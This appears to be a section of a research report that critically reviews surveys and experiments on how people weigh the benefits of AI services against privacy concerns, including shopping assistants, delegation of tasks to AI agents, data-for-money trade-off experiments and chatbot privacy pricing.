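The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), produced with the Alan Turing Institute, shows why it is worth asking about both benefits and concerns. In late 2024, NatCen, a British research organisation, surveyed 3,513 UK adults from its randomly recruited panel, who could name both for each of eight uses of AI. Driverless cars were the least popular use, yet 63% of people saw accessibility as a major benefit. AI that assesses cancer risk was much more popular, but 64% worried that it would lead to overreliance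 on technology and a loss of professional judgement.

The two institutes also use a net benefit score, which sets each person's view of the benefits against their level of concern. Such a score is useful for ranking technologies, but it hides ambivalence just as a single scale from bad to good does, because two top ratings and two bottom ratings both come out at zero. Psychologists have an index that separates the two cases:

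ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

P is the person's positive rating and N is their negative rating. The first term rises with the strength of the two feelings, and the second subtracts the difference between them. On scales from 1 to 5, two ratings of 5 give an ambivalence score of 5, two ratings of 1 give 1, and a 5 and a 1 give −1.

Four studies from 2026 collected ratings of this kind but report averages, percentages and correlations rather than an index. In one of them, the percentages are high enough to show a minimum overlap. *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (Zhou, Hoda and Ling, 2026) surveyed 275 Australian adults, mostly about AI-written summaries of medical consultations. Of these adults, 76.4% thought the summaries could save time for patients and carers, and 62.9% worried that AI tools might make errors that put their health at risk, so at least 39.3% must have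 held both views. In addition, 66.9% were concerned about how AI healthcare tools might use their data and 64.4% were likely to consent to AI summaries, so at least 31.3% were concerned but still likely to consent.

These minimums are far above the minimum of about 5% implied by Ipsos's worldwide figures on excitement and nervousness. Part of the difference may come from the statements, since it is easy to agree that a summary "could" save time without caring much about it. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which raises both percentages. The statement about time concerned summaries, while the one about errors concerned AI health tools in general, so some respondents may have had different products in mind.

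King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of 2,055 UK adults surveyed in June 2026 deliberately limited how much AI they use, including some who were positive about it. Kate Devlin, one of the researchers, said that many individuals hold both positive and negative opinions of AI at once. She may well be right, but the main published result doesn't measure how many people see plenty of both risks and benefits. It comes from a question about whether AI has more risks or more benefits, to which 52% answered risks and 34% benefits.

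### How a path model separates two routes

The same feature can make people both keener on a product and more worried about it. Researchers estimate the two effects with a path model, which is a set of linked regressions. The first regressions predict attitudes, such as trust, from the product's features. The last predicts an outcome, such as intention to buy, from both the attitudes and the features. Multiplying the coefficients along a path from a feature through an attitude to the outcome gives the size of that path, and adding up the paths gives the total indirect association. The direct association is the link between the feature and the outcome that remains after accounting for attitudes.

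Zhuo, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *When Trust and Privacy Pull in Opposite Directions*, surveyed 588 Chinese online shoppers. Each shopper used the AI assistant of Taobao, a large shopping site, to look for craft products costing 150 to 250 yuan. The shoppers then used seven-point scales to rate the assistant's features (information quality, personalization, explanations and responsiveness) and their attitudes toward it (usefulness, trust and privacy concern). They also said how likely they were to buy the recommended product.

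Personalization was linked to the intention to buy through three paths. The coefficients are in standard deviations. The first means that, among shoppers who rated the other features the same, those who rated personalization one standard deviation higher rated usefulness 0.218 standard deviations higher.

| Route from personalization | Personalization to attitude | Attitude to intention to buy | Product |
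|---|---|---|---|
| Through usefulness | 0.218 | 0.322 | 0.070 |
| Through trust | 0.303 | 0.336 | 0.102 |
| Through privacy concern | 0.730 | −0.350 | −0.255 |
| Total indirect association | | | −0.084 |

The two positive routes add up to 0.172, and the negative one more than cancels them. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from −0.205 to 0.041, which includes zero, so the total is not statistically significant. Personalization still has a clear link to all three attitudes, which would be missed by looking only at the total.

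Personalization also had a direct association of 0.324 with the intention to buy. Adding the indirect association of −0.084 gives a significant overall association of about 0.24. Shoppers who found the assistant more personalized were therefore more inclined to buy, despite their greater concern about privacy. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the direct association may reflect better-matched products, but they did not measure this.

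The estimate for the negative route, through privacy concern, is probably too large. In the model, all four features can affect usefulness and trust, but only personalization can affect privacy concern. Shoppers who rated the other three features highly were also more concerned about privacy, so the estimated link between personalization and privacy concern includes those associations too. Re-estimated from the published correlations with all four features included, the link falls from 0.73 to about 0.40. The privacy route then shrinks to about −0.14, and the total indirect association becomes about 0.03. The routes still have opposite signs and roughly cancel, but privacy no longer outweighs usefulness and trust.

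The coefficient on privacy concern is negative even though the simple correlation between privacy concern and intention to buy was positive, at 0.236. More worried shoppers also rated the assistant higher on usefulness, trust and personalization, all of which were associated with wanting to buy. The coefficient fell to 0.030 once Zhuo and colleagues adjusted for usefulness, to −0.107 when they added trust, and to −0.308 when they added personalization. The negative coefficient therefore means that among shoppers who find the assistant equally useful, trustworthy and personalized, the more worried ones are less inclined to buy.

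Trust and privacy concern were positively correlated (0.491), which suggests that many shoppers had mixed feelings. If shoppers had split into one group that felt trust and another that worried about privacy, the correlation would have been negative.

Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers throughout a questionnaire. The privacy statements and the favourable ones used the same agree–disagree scale, and all nine measures were positively correlated with one another. Zhuo and colleagues tested for this tendency by adding to their model a factor that influenced every answer. It barely improved the model's fit, but they accept that the test cannot rule the problem out.

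They also found that privacy concern was more strongly linked to intention to buy among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI. For shoppers one standard deviation above average in self-rated AI literacy, intention to buy was 0.39 points lower for each extra point of privacy concern. For those one standard deviation below average, it was only 0.05 points lower, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Higher trust went with a higher intention to buy, and this link was also stronger among people who rated their AI literacy higher. People who know more about AI may be better at acting on their worries, or they may answer questionnaires more consistently.

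### Privacy and intrusion in virtual try-on

A second shopping study suggests that feeling disturbed puts people off more than worrying about data does. Mao, Cui and Wang (2026), in *Contextualizing the privacy paradox*, studied virtual try-on, in which an AI shows how clothes would look on the user's body. They had 709 people aged 18 to 30 in the cities around Shanghai watch a demonstration, try Google's version and fill in a questionnaire.

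The study's privacy questions covered the storage of body measurements, the linking of faces to identities and the commercial use of data. Three separate statements measured intrusiveness. One was about discomfort with excessive data collection, and the other two were about recommendations that interfere with shopping decisions and disruption while using the platform. Intrusiveness as measured here is therefore at least as close to a loss of consumer autonomy as to a loss of privacy.

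| Route to intention to use | Intrusiveness | Privacy concern |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.328 | 0.014 |
| Through attitude to the service | −0.071 | −0.014 |
| Through perceived control | −0.067 | not in the model |
| Sum | −0.466 | 0.000 |

The direct figure for privacy comes from the article's text. Its table lists 0.140, which looks like a misprint because a coefficient that large would not have the reported p-value of 0.660.

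Privacy concern also has no net effect here, because its effects through both routes are tiny. In the Taobao study, personalization had no net effect because large effects in opposite directions cancelled out.

The two studies also differ on how strongly personalization correlates with privacy concern. The correlation was 0.684 among the Taobao shoppers and 0.084 among the users of virtual try-on. This may be because a shopping assistant that guesses someone's taste from a conversation reveals how much it has inferred, whereas someone who uploads a photograph has already handed over the data, however well the clothes suit them.

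The questionnaires may also explain it. Mao and colleagues asked "to what extent" people were concerned about privacy, while their other questions mostly asked for agreement with a statement. Privacy concern had almost no correlation with anything else they measured, including discomfort about excessive data collection (its correlation with intrusiveness as a whole was 0.024). People who worry about a platform storing their measurements would presumably be more uncomfortable than others when it collects too much, so this result casts some doubt on the privacy questions. It also makes it more plausible that the high correlations on Taobao come from people's habits in answering questionnaires.

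The typical respondent was keen to use the technology and not very worried about privacy, so most probably did not feel much of the paradox in the article's title. Answers to the privacy questions averaged between 3.1 and 3.5 on the seven-point scale, below its midpoint of 4, while answers about intention to use averaged between 5.7 and 6.0. The privacy answers varied widely, so a minority may have been both worried and keen.

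### What people would hand over

Each of these shopping studies covers a single service, so neither can show whether the same person welcomes AI for one task and refuses it for another. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 tasks, five for each of nine domains of life. They asked 289 American adults about one random task from every domain. The tasks include "Travel Booking" and "Journaling", which match the two choices made by the woman with the cancelled flight.

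For each task, respondents imagined an AI agent that could do the whole job and rated how much of it they would want the agent to do, from none (0) to all (4). They also rated their trust in the agent, their privacy concern, the money they expected to save and several other things, and named the most they would pay. This produced 2,601 sets of ratings.

| Domain | Average automation preference (0–4) | Median price, one-time service | Median price, monthly |
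|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5 | $3 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 | $5 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 | $10 | $5 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10 | $5 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10 | $5 |
| Workplace | 1.96 | $15 | $8.99 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 | $10 | $5 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10 | $5 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | $5 | $2 |

The same people rated all nine domains, so a difference between travellers and people with mental health problems cannot explain the gap between 2.40 and 1.51. This is good evidence that ratings depend on the task. But individual answers varied widely around the averages. For mental health tasks, 31.8% of answers were "none" and 10.0% were "the entire amount".

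The domains rank differently on privacy concern than on desired automation. Privacy concern was highest for mental health and personal finance, at 3.32 out of 5 for both, but people wanted much more automation in finance than in mental health. Creative work ranked second lowest on both privacy concern (2.46) and desired automation. Something other than privacy must be making people reluctant to automate it, perhaps enjoyment of the work or a wish for the result to be their own.

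Wheeler and colleagues put all the ratings into one regression to find out which were associated with a preference for more automation. The regression controlled for the domain, the task's position within its domain, and respondents' demographics and experience with AI. Each coefficient gives the change in automation preference for a one-point increase on a five-point scale, except the coefficient for earlier use, which is a yes-or-no question.

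| Predictor | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent to do the task | 0.473 | 0.420 to 0.526 |
| Wanting the AI to lead if it works in a team with humans | 0.200 | 0.140 to 0.260 |
| Having used AI for the task before | 0.164 | 0.075 to 0.253 |
| Expecting to save money | 0.074 | 0.034 to 0.113 |
| Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling | −0.077 | −0.120 to −0.034 |
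| Privacy concern | 0.003 | −0.036 to 0.043 |

A four-point increase in trust, from the lowest level to the highest, is associated with an increase of about 1.9 points in automation preference, nearly half the scale. The same increase in savings is associated with a rise of about 0.3 points, and in lost fulfilment with a fall of about 0.3. For privacy, the corresponding change is less than 0.2 points even at the ends of the confidence interval. The null result is therefore precise, and a larger sample would be unlikely to produce a large coefficient in the same regression.

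The coefficient for trust is weaker evidence than it looks, because asking how much someone trusts an agent "to complete this task for you" is close to asking how much of the task they want it to do. Someone who would hate to hand over a diary may report low trust for that reason, even if they don't doubt the agent's skill.

The regression also does not include a rating of how much time or effort people expected to save, which is the central benefit in the AI paradox. The question about savings covered only money, and only respondents who wanted a lot of automation were shown the question that listed saving time as a reason. The study therefore cannot directly compare convenience with the objections.

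### How privacy could matter despite the null result

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that privacy is one consideration among several and does not by itself rule out automation. Their regression supports only the narrower claim that, among people who trust the agent equally and are judging tasks in the same domain, those who are more concerned about privacy want about as much automation as those who are less concerned.

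Privacy concern could still reduce preference for automation by lowering trust. Suppose each extra point of privacy concern lowered trust in the agent by 0.3 points. Since each point of trust is associated with 0.473 points more automation preference, the indirect effect would be about −0.14 for each point of concern (−0.3 × 0.473). Over the whole scale, that is almost −0.6, nearly twice the figure for lost fulfilment. The privacy coefficient in the regression could still be 0.003, because it excludes any effect that passes through trust.

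The 0.3 is invented, and the evidence on whether privacy concern lowers trust is mixed. Ipsos found that Americans trust AI tools least on privacy, which suggests that concern about data lowers trust. Among the Taobao shoppers, however, those who were more concerned trusted the assistant more. A path model of the delegation survey would at least show whether the data are consistent with privacy concern affecting automation preference through trust.

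Another reason for caution is that the average preferences are probably too high for the country as a whole. Wheeler and colleagues accepted only people who had used AI, and recruited them through their own contacts and Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these respondents, 61.9% had a positive attitude to AI and 54% used chatbots or similar tools at least daily. In NORC's poll, by comparison, 38% of American adults never used AI in their personal lives.

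It is less clear that the sample distorts the result for privacy. The sample left out people who avoid AI entirely because of privacy worries, which would make privacy look less important than it is. But Annenberg found that users and non-users were equally likely to expect AI to harm privacy, so there may be few such people. The adjustment for trust is a more serious problem than the sample.

### How much control people want to keep

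Wheeler and colleagues argue that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI carries out much of a task while a human keeps authority over the important decisions. In this report's terms, system autonomy is high for routine steps and low for important ones. One respondent wanted an agent to arrange appointments but ask for approval before confirming them.

When respondents wanted at least a little automation of a task, they described in their own words how the AI should do it. A researcher sorted 2,156 of these answers. Only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve, choose or overrule, while 66.2% asked for help or collaboration and 48.0% asked the AI to do the task or produce the result. Since 25.6% asked for both, about 41% asked for help without asking the AI to do the work, and about 22% did the reverse.

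The 8.8% is a poor estimate of how many people want control. Respondents were not asked about approval, and a person who writes "book me a cheap flight" may assume she will see the price before she pays. People who wanted no AI at all, and who may care most about control, did not get the question. But a request for help doesn't imply a wish to sign off on the agent's decisions, so the 66.2% shows only that many people expect to take part in the task.

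The multiple-choice answers give some support to bounded autonomy. On five-point scales, average trust was 3.02 for an AI agent alone, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a team of both. When asked how far the AI should take the lead in such a team, respondents gave an average of 2.65. Answers to a question about collaboration averaged 3.24, but they are weaker evidence than the article suggests. Wheeler and colleagues describe them as desired collaboration, whereas the question was how much collaboration would be "needed for successful completion". People who think agents make mistakes could give a high answer even if they would rather not be involved.

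When asked directly in the Australian health survey, 88.0% said they would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed AI-written summaries before sharing them, and 90.9% said clinicians should remain responsible for the accuracy of what the AI produces. Medical records are more sensitive than most of the 45 tasks, and a doctor's check is different from one's own approval, but much of the gap between 8.8% and 88.0% must come from the questions. Few people will object to an extra check when nobody mentions that it takes the doctor's time. Asking people to choose between an immediate summary and a reviewed one that arrives two days later would better show how much the review is worth to them.

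### What people say they would pay

Asking for a price makes respondents put a value on delegation, although nobody in this survey had to pay. Across all tasks, the median was $10 for a one-time service and $5 a month for a subscription. For one-time services, 28.8% of answers were zero. Wheeler and colleagues report medians because a few answers were extreme, including one of $200,000.

People most wanted to automate travel tasks, but the median one-time price they offered was only $5, the same as for mental health. Workplace tasks ranked sixth in preference but drew the highest median price, $15. This may be because booking sites and map apps already do much of travel planning for free, while help with a job application could lead to a higher salary.

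Each extra point of automation preference was associated with 43% higher odds of naming a price above zero for a one-time service. Among people who would pay, neither automation preference nor trust was clearly linked to the amount, but those who expected to save more money offered more.

More surprisingly, among people who would pay at all, each extra point of privacy concern was associated with willingness to pay a one-time price about 8% higher. People with more concerns may have assumed that a paid service would protect their data better than a free one, or they may have been more worried about the tasks they valued most. The link was weaker for monthly prices and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

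A price of zero is also hard to interpret, because it does not always mean that the person rejects AI. In mental health, where 43.9% of the one-time prices were zero, many people probably did not want the service. In other domains, someone who gave a price of zero may be glad to use the agent but expect it to be free, as many chatbots are.

### The limits of a single questionnaire

All four studies surveyed people only once, so cause and effect are hard to separate. The direction of the arrows in a path model comes from the researchers' theory. In the Taobao study, they run from personalization through trust to the intention to buy. But a shopper who has just found a vase she loves may therefore decide that the assistant understood her and deserves trust, which would produce much the same correlations.

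Good statistical fit does not establish which factor influences which, because models with some arrows reversed can fit the same data equally well. Zhuo and colleagues compared a few arrangements of the arrows, and adding one from usefulness to trust did not significantly improve the fit.

Nobody varied the products either. All the Taobao shoppers used the same assistant, so differences in how personalized they found it came from their conversations and expectations. Someone who already trusted Taobao might have rated everything about its assistant more highly, and Zhuo and colleagues did not measure earlier trust in the site. An experiment could remove this problem by giving a random half of the shoppers an assistant without personalization, which would show the overall effect of personalization on buying. It would not by itself prove that the effect works through trust or privacy concern,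 because shoppers who differ in those attitudes may still differ in other ways.

The studies also measured intentions and wishes rather than actions. Participants in the delegation study answered questions about imaginary agents, so they had no experience of those agents making mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight or showing someone's diary to a stranger. One such mistake could change a person's answers about both trust and privacy.

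The Australian survey included a small test of how people react to AI's work. Participants read part of a fictional conversation between a doctor and a patient's granddaughter, then two short summaries of it, one by OpenAI's GPT-4 and one by a general practitioner. They did not know which was which. The AI's summary was the one 70.9% would rather have received, and 61.8% found it more empathetic or patient-centred. Only 53.8% identified it as the AI's, little better than guessing.

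Later in the same questionnaire, 42.2% agreed that suspecting a summary was AI-generated would reduce their trust in it. Yet most of those who had correctly identified the AI's summary still rated it more empathetic and better at capturing the key issues. People may therefore overestimate how much knowing that AI wrote something would affect them. But the comparison is a weak test because there was only one pair of summaries, the AI's always came first, and the doctor had misspelled the granddaughter's name. Zhou and colleagues also did not ask how much participants trusted each summary, and a patient can find a text clear and kind while doubting that it is correct.

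## Experiments on trading personal data for AI services

A questionnaire can record that someone worries about her data and wants an AI service anyway, but it leaves open how much the worry is worth to her. Experimenters try to find out by making people choose between their data and something else they want, usually a small sum of money. Most start from the privacy calculus. In its simplest form, a person discloses data if

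B > p × C

where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability that disclosure leads to harm, and C is the cost of that harm.

Suppose the woman with the cancelled flight has to let the booking agent read her email to find her reservation. This would save her an hour, which she values at 20 euros. She thinks there is a 1 in 200 chance that her messages will leak, and that a leak would do 2,000 euros' worth of damage. The expected cost is 10 euros, so she agrees. She is still worried, and would pay up to 10 euros to remove the risk. If the agent also required her therapy journal, and a leak of that would be ten times as bad, the expected cost would be 100 euros and she would refuse.

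In this example the woman's worry is consistent with sharing her email, because the worry is one side of the calculation. But she has to know p, the chance of a leak. If she knows only that p is between 0.1% and 5%, the expected cost of sharing is between 2 and 100 euros, and she can't use the rule to decide.

### Giving up data for little

Early experiments seemed to show that people put almost no value on privacy. In one, described in Cofone's *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), Beresford and colleagues let participants buy from either of two stores, one of which asked for more sensitive information. Participants tended to choose the cheaper store even when it was the one asking for more sensitive information, and they showed no preference when prices were equal. The second result is harder to reconcile with the privacy calculus, because even a slight worry about privacy should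 decide the choice when neither store is cheaper. Perhaps participants didn't notice what the stores asked for. In another experiment, by Tsai and colleagues, people paid moderately more to buy from sites with better privacy protection, but only when information about privacy was prominent.

*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) showed that people's choices about privacy depend heavily on how the options are presented. Research assistants stopped women at the entrances of two clothing stores in a mall near Pittsburgh and offered each a gift card for filling in a short survey. A $10 card was anonymous, while with a $12 card the researchers would link the shopper's name to her purchases. Some of the 349 women were given one card and could immediately swap it for the other, while others chose between the two.

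| How the shopper got her card | Ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Received the anonymous card, could swap | 52.1% |
| Chose, with the anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Chose, with the identified card described first | 26.7% |
| Received the identified card, could swap | 9.7% |

All four groups had the same two options, so the privacy calculus predicts the same percentage in every group. But about half of the women who already had anonymity turned down $2 to keep it, while only one in ten of those without it gave up $2 to get it. A fifth group chose between a $12 anonymous card and a $10 identified one, and 95.7% took the $12 anonymous card, so the women evidently understood the offer.

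Acquisti and colleagues calculate that people demanded 5.47 times as much to give up privacy as they would pay to get it, compared with an average ratio of 2.92 for ordinary goods. The 5.47 figure is less reliable than the percentages because it assumes that anonymity was worth either nothing or exactly $2 to each woman. The ratio is therefore essentially 52.1 divided by 9.7, and a different price gap between the cards could have changed it.

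Those who chose anonymity mostly said that they did not want anyone to track them, and only one mentioned a risk. For many of them, then, the cost was being watched at all, whether or not any harm followed. To allow for this, the rule needs another term:

B > p × C + c

where c is what the person would pay to avoid the exposure itself.

The best-known field experiment is *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), whose results first circulated in 2017. It was part of the launch of a digital wallet for thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students a free pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. This shows that a small reward can outweigh concern for friends' privacy, but students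 might be more careful with their own bank details.

The students' choice of wallet is better evidence of an attitude–behaviour gap, because Athey and colleagues could compare it with what the same students said about privacy. The wallets differed in how much they exposed their users to companies and the government. They appeared on the screen in random order, yet the order affected which one students adopted, often against their stated preferences. Giving students more information about the privacy trade-offs did not make their choices more consistent.

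### Data leaks compared with a lottery

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment that involved an AI service and separated the financial risk of disclosure from dislike of the exposure. None of the experiments above did either. The 610 participants, recruited from a crowd-work site, received a fixed $3.25 plus any coins they earned, worth two cents each.

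Participants first answered questions about themselves and completed tasks that measured their patience, attitude to risk and generosity. They then chose between two baskets of products on an imaginary shopping site. The standard basket paid 20 coins. A basket personalised by an AI paid 35, but participants who chose it had to submit three pieces of their data and risked facing a price 30 coins higher in the next stage.

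Erlei and colleagues varied the reason for the higher price. In one version, the demographic data that participants had submitted (gender, age and income range) might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm. In another, the results of the three tasks, which showed their preferences, might leak instead. In the neutral version, participants also submitted demographic data, but nothing leaked, and a lottery decided who paid a surcharge of 30 coins. Half of the participants knew that the probability was 30%, while the other half knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, which economists call ambiguity.

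The money at stake was the same in all three versions, so lower uptake of the AI under the threat of a leak would reflect c, the dislike of exposure. With a 30% risk, the AI adds 15 coins and the expected surcharge is 9, for an expected gain of 6. Someone who cared only about average earnings would take the AI, and someone who disliked the exposure would refuse it only if c was more than 6 coins, or 12 cents. With a 50% risk, the expected gain is zero, so any dislike of exposure would be enough reason to refuse.

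| Reason for a higher price | Chose the AI, 30% probability | Chose the AI, 10–50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | about 50% | 56% |
| Leak of preference data | about 50% | 42% |
| Leak of demographic data | about 50% | 34% |

The risk of a leak deterred no more people than a lottery did when they knew the odds, but it deterred many more when the odds were vague. The difference between the two kinds of data could easily be due to chance.

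About half of the people in the lottery groups turned down a favourable gamble that involved no data leak. Without these groups, Erlei and colleagues might have attributed all the refusals in the leak versions to privacy concerns, when many people just dislike risking money.

Their conclusion that known risks do not deter people is less certain than the effect under ambiguity. Each group had only about 100 members, so the experiments could have missed a true difference of up to about 14 points when the odds were known, which is as large as the drop for preference data under ambiguity. If exactly half of each known-odds group chose the AI, the 22-point drop for demographic data under ambiguity would be significantly larger than the change with known odds, but the 14-point drop for preference data would not.

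Erlei and colleagues suggest that vague odds make people pessimistic. If participants assume that the chance of a leak is near 50%, they can expect to earn almost nothing extra by using the AI, so even a small dislike of leaks can put them off using it. In a questionnaire afterwards, people in the leak groups reported stronger feelings of betrayal than people in the lottery groups, whether or not they had known the odds. But general pessimism would also have put people off the lottery, and vague odds didn't do that. For the explanation to hold, people must be more pessimistic about leaks than about lotteries. This is plausible, since they have heard of many leaks and have no reason to expect bad luck in a draw.

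Before a second round, participants could bid for a label guaranteeing that the AI would not leak their data. A computer drew a random price between 0 and 30 coins, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Under this procedure, people do best by bidding what the label is worth to them. The label could be worth at most 15 coins, because the AI adds only that much to the standard basket. Participants who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, and those who had refused it bid 13.6.

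Erlei and colleagues interpret these bids as strong demand for verified privacy. However, the lottery groups, who bid only to avoid a surcharge, offered about as much as the leak groups. The ideal bid for someone who had refused the AI was also the midpoint of the permitted range, where people who are unsure may well bid anyway. The changes in bids are better evidence, because people raised their bids by about 3 to 4 coins after learning that their data had leaked, while those who had lost the lottery barely changed theirs.

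The stakes were small, and the leak was artificial because the data reached only an algorithm. Erlei and colleagues expect people to react more strongly when other people can see the data.

### What chatbot users would pay

Evidence from chatbot users supports that expectation. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each respondent made six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans and could decline both. The plans varied at random in price, whether employees or other people might read the conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

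Random variation in the plans makes it possible to estimate the dollar value of each feature. A plan without human review was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be chosen, and each extra dollar a month lowered a plan's chance of being chosen by about one point. A price increase of about $11 a month would therefore offset the appeal of having no human review.

| Feature | Worth per month |
|---|---|
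| No human review of conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 |

People seem to mind a stranger reading their words much more than a model being trained on them. Avoiding human review was worth $9.45 to users for tasks they did not consider sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, while avoiding training was worth $2.42 and $4.35. Users most concerned about privacy would pay more than $15 to avoid human review and nearly $7 to avoid training, whereas the delegation survey by Wheeler and colleagues found no clear link between privacy concern and how much people wanted to automate.

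Nobody had to pay, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts. The amounts also leave out the occasions when people wanted neither plan, and some of those people may have cared most about privacy. Although 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, only 18% said they had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Suitable plans may not have been available.

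*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports an earlier survey in which most respondents would not share personal data with a chatbot to get more personalised responses. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, where the reward was cash and people knew the odds, about half shared their personal data.

### Personalised offers in a shopping street

Customers like offers that suit them, but a shop can make such offers only by collecting data that customers may not want it to have. Marketing researchers call this the personalization–privacy paradox. *Snakes and Ladders* (Canhoto, Keegan and Ryzhikh, 2023) reports interviews with 18 women aged 18 to 30 who were approached outside a fashion store on Regent Street in London and shown a personalised offer. The offer was for users of the street's own app, which used beacons in the shops to locate customers and AI to choose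 what to send them.

Most of the women liked the idea, mainly because of the discounts. They were willing to share their clothes size or favourite colours, which were obviously relevant to the offer. They disagreed more about sharing their location. Three regarded tracking as a natural extension of what happens online, but the others had reservations, and some called it creepy. Yet the women also expected highly targeted offers, and an app has to know where someone is to send her an offer as she passes a shop.

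Some of their objections were more about autonomy than privacy. One woman compared the messages to a sales assistant running into the street and grabbing her. Others wanted to choose when notifications arrived, or to delete gifts from their purchase history so that a present for their father, for example, would not affect their own recommendations. A shop could meet these requests without collecting less data, and an editable history might even improve its recommendations.

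These interviews show that one person can want an offer and object to the tracking behind it, but not how common this is or whether such people would accept the offer. The women gave up nothing during the interview. The interviewer also told them that the company could track their movements and asked how they felt about it, a question likely to prompt discomfort. Canhoto and colleagues cite a trade report in which 98.6% of the app's users had created a profile and signed up for personalised content. This figure does not establish a gap between attitudes and behaviour, since people who install an app for its offers are probably keener on them than the average passer-by.

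### Why worried people disclose

The privacy calculus, which treats disclosure as a rational trade, predicts that people will protect data more when a leak would hurt more and less when the reward is larger. People mostly behaved this way. Zou's respondents put a higher price on privacy for sensitive tasks, the women on Regent Street treated their clothes size differently from their location, and the students disclosed more when offered pizza. But the theory also requires people to put a reasonably stable value on their privacy. The gift card experiment is strong evidence against this, because the share choosing anonymity ranged from 10% to 52% across randomly assigned groups. The privacy calculus is therefore a fair guide to what makes people more or less willing to disclose data, but it predicts poorly how much they would pay for privacy.

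A second explanation is that people give too little weight to future harm. The reward is immediate and a data leak may be years away, so they take the reward and later regret it. Cofone argues that uncertainty can lead to the same behaviour. Someone who does not know how likely or how severe a harm would be may reasonably prefer a certain benefit.

To distinguish the effects of temptation and uncertainty on privacy choices, Cofone offered 357 Americans a choice between two Starbucks vouchers. One was worth $7, but a website would publish the person's name and favourite drink, while the other was worth $5 and kept them private. Participants could decide at once or wait a week for an email with more details about the website. Waiting cost $1 for one group, deciding at once cost $1 for another, and both were free for a third. People who expect to give in to temptation should pay to lock in the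 private voucher early, while people who are uncertain should pay to wait for the details. Cofone found that participants valued the flexibility to wait more than the chance to commit themselves.

This favours the uncertainty explanation, but the experiment was not a hard test of temptation. Everyone received their voucher a week after the email, so even those who waited did not have the reward in front of them when they decided. The experiment also asked for deliberately harmless information, such as a favourite coffee, which is far less revealing than years of conversations with a chatbot.

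Cofone holds that uncertainty about harm leads people to disclose, which appears to conflict with the leak experiment, where Erlei and colleagues found that vague odds made people refuse. The two findings may be compatible because the uncertainty was of different kinds. Participants in the experiment had just read that a leak was possible, that its probability could be as high as 50%, and exactly how much they would lose. In everyday life, people aren't told the odds or what the harm would be, so they can easily treat the risk as zero. An experiment could test this explanation by offering the same AI service with no warning, a vague warning or a precise one.

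The evidence is divided on whether better information leads people to protect their privacy more. Zou found that about 60% of users did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who knew used 0.34 more protective tools, such as temporary chats or deleting their history, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. Zou concludes that knowledge matters more than concern, but the two figures are hard to compare because knowledge is a yes-or-no measure, and a two-point difference in concern is associated with the same 0.34 extra tools. Using the tools may also lead to knowledge, since people who look for the privacy settings are likely to learn about training there. The MIT study is stronger evidence because it was an experiment, and students who received more information did not act more in line with their preferences.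 Svirsky (2018), in *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, also concludes from an online experiment that ignorance cannot fully explain why people who value privacy share so much, and neither can the idea that their actions reveal what they really want.

Resignation is a further possibility. People may disclose because they believe that refusing is useless. The rule at the start of this section assumes that someone who refuses is safe. If companies can get the data anyway, what matters is how much disclosure adds to the risk:

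B > (p if she discloses − p if she refuses) × C

Suppose the woman believes that her email has a 20% chance of leaking if she shares it with the agent and a 19% chance if she doesn't. If a leak would cost her 2,000 euros, refusing lowers her expected loss by only 20 euros, from 400 to 380. The hour the agent would save her is worth at least as much. Someone who is resigned to losing her privacy can therefore be far more worried about a leak than someone who refuses to share.

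One of the women on Regent Street reasoned this way, saying that anyone who wanted to track her could, because they already had the data. Erlei and colleagues also mention resignation as a possible reason why, in their second round, people who had suffered a leak or lost the lottery had about six times the odds of choosing the AI. This support is weak because only people who had chosen the AI in the first round could suffer a leak, and the regression does not adjust for that choice. The result may just show that the same people chose the AI twice. The threat of a leak also no longer deterred people in the second round, perhaps because they had become resigned or had learned that a leak cost them 60 cents. A direct test would vary whether refusing keeps the data private and measure whether more people refuse when it does.

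Solove (2021) argues in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* that there is no paradox. In the experiments, people make decisions about risk with particular data in a particular setting, whereas their attitudes to privacy are much more general. Solove therefore considers it a mistake to infer from these decisions how much people value privacy overall. Likewise, someone can tell a pollster that she cares about privacy without indicating whether she would share personal data for a $2 discount at a clothing store.

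The objection works well against reading the gift-card study as proof of hypocrisy, because Acquisti and colleagues did not compare the women's choices with their attitudes. Zou's prices also support the objection, since a user who would pay $11.20 to keep strangers out of her conversations but $2.97 to keep those conversations out of training data does not have a single attitude to privacy that one choice could confirm or refute. The objection works less well against the wallet study, which compared students' privacy preferences with a choice that bore directly on them. Their choices still differed from their preferences, partly because of the order in which the options were listed.

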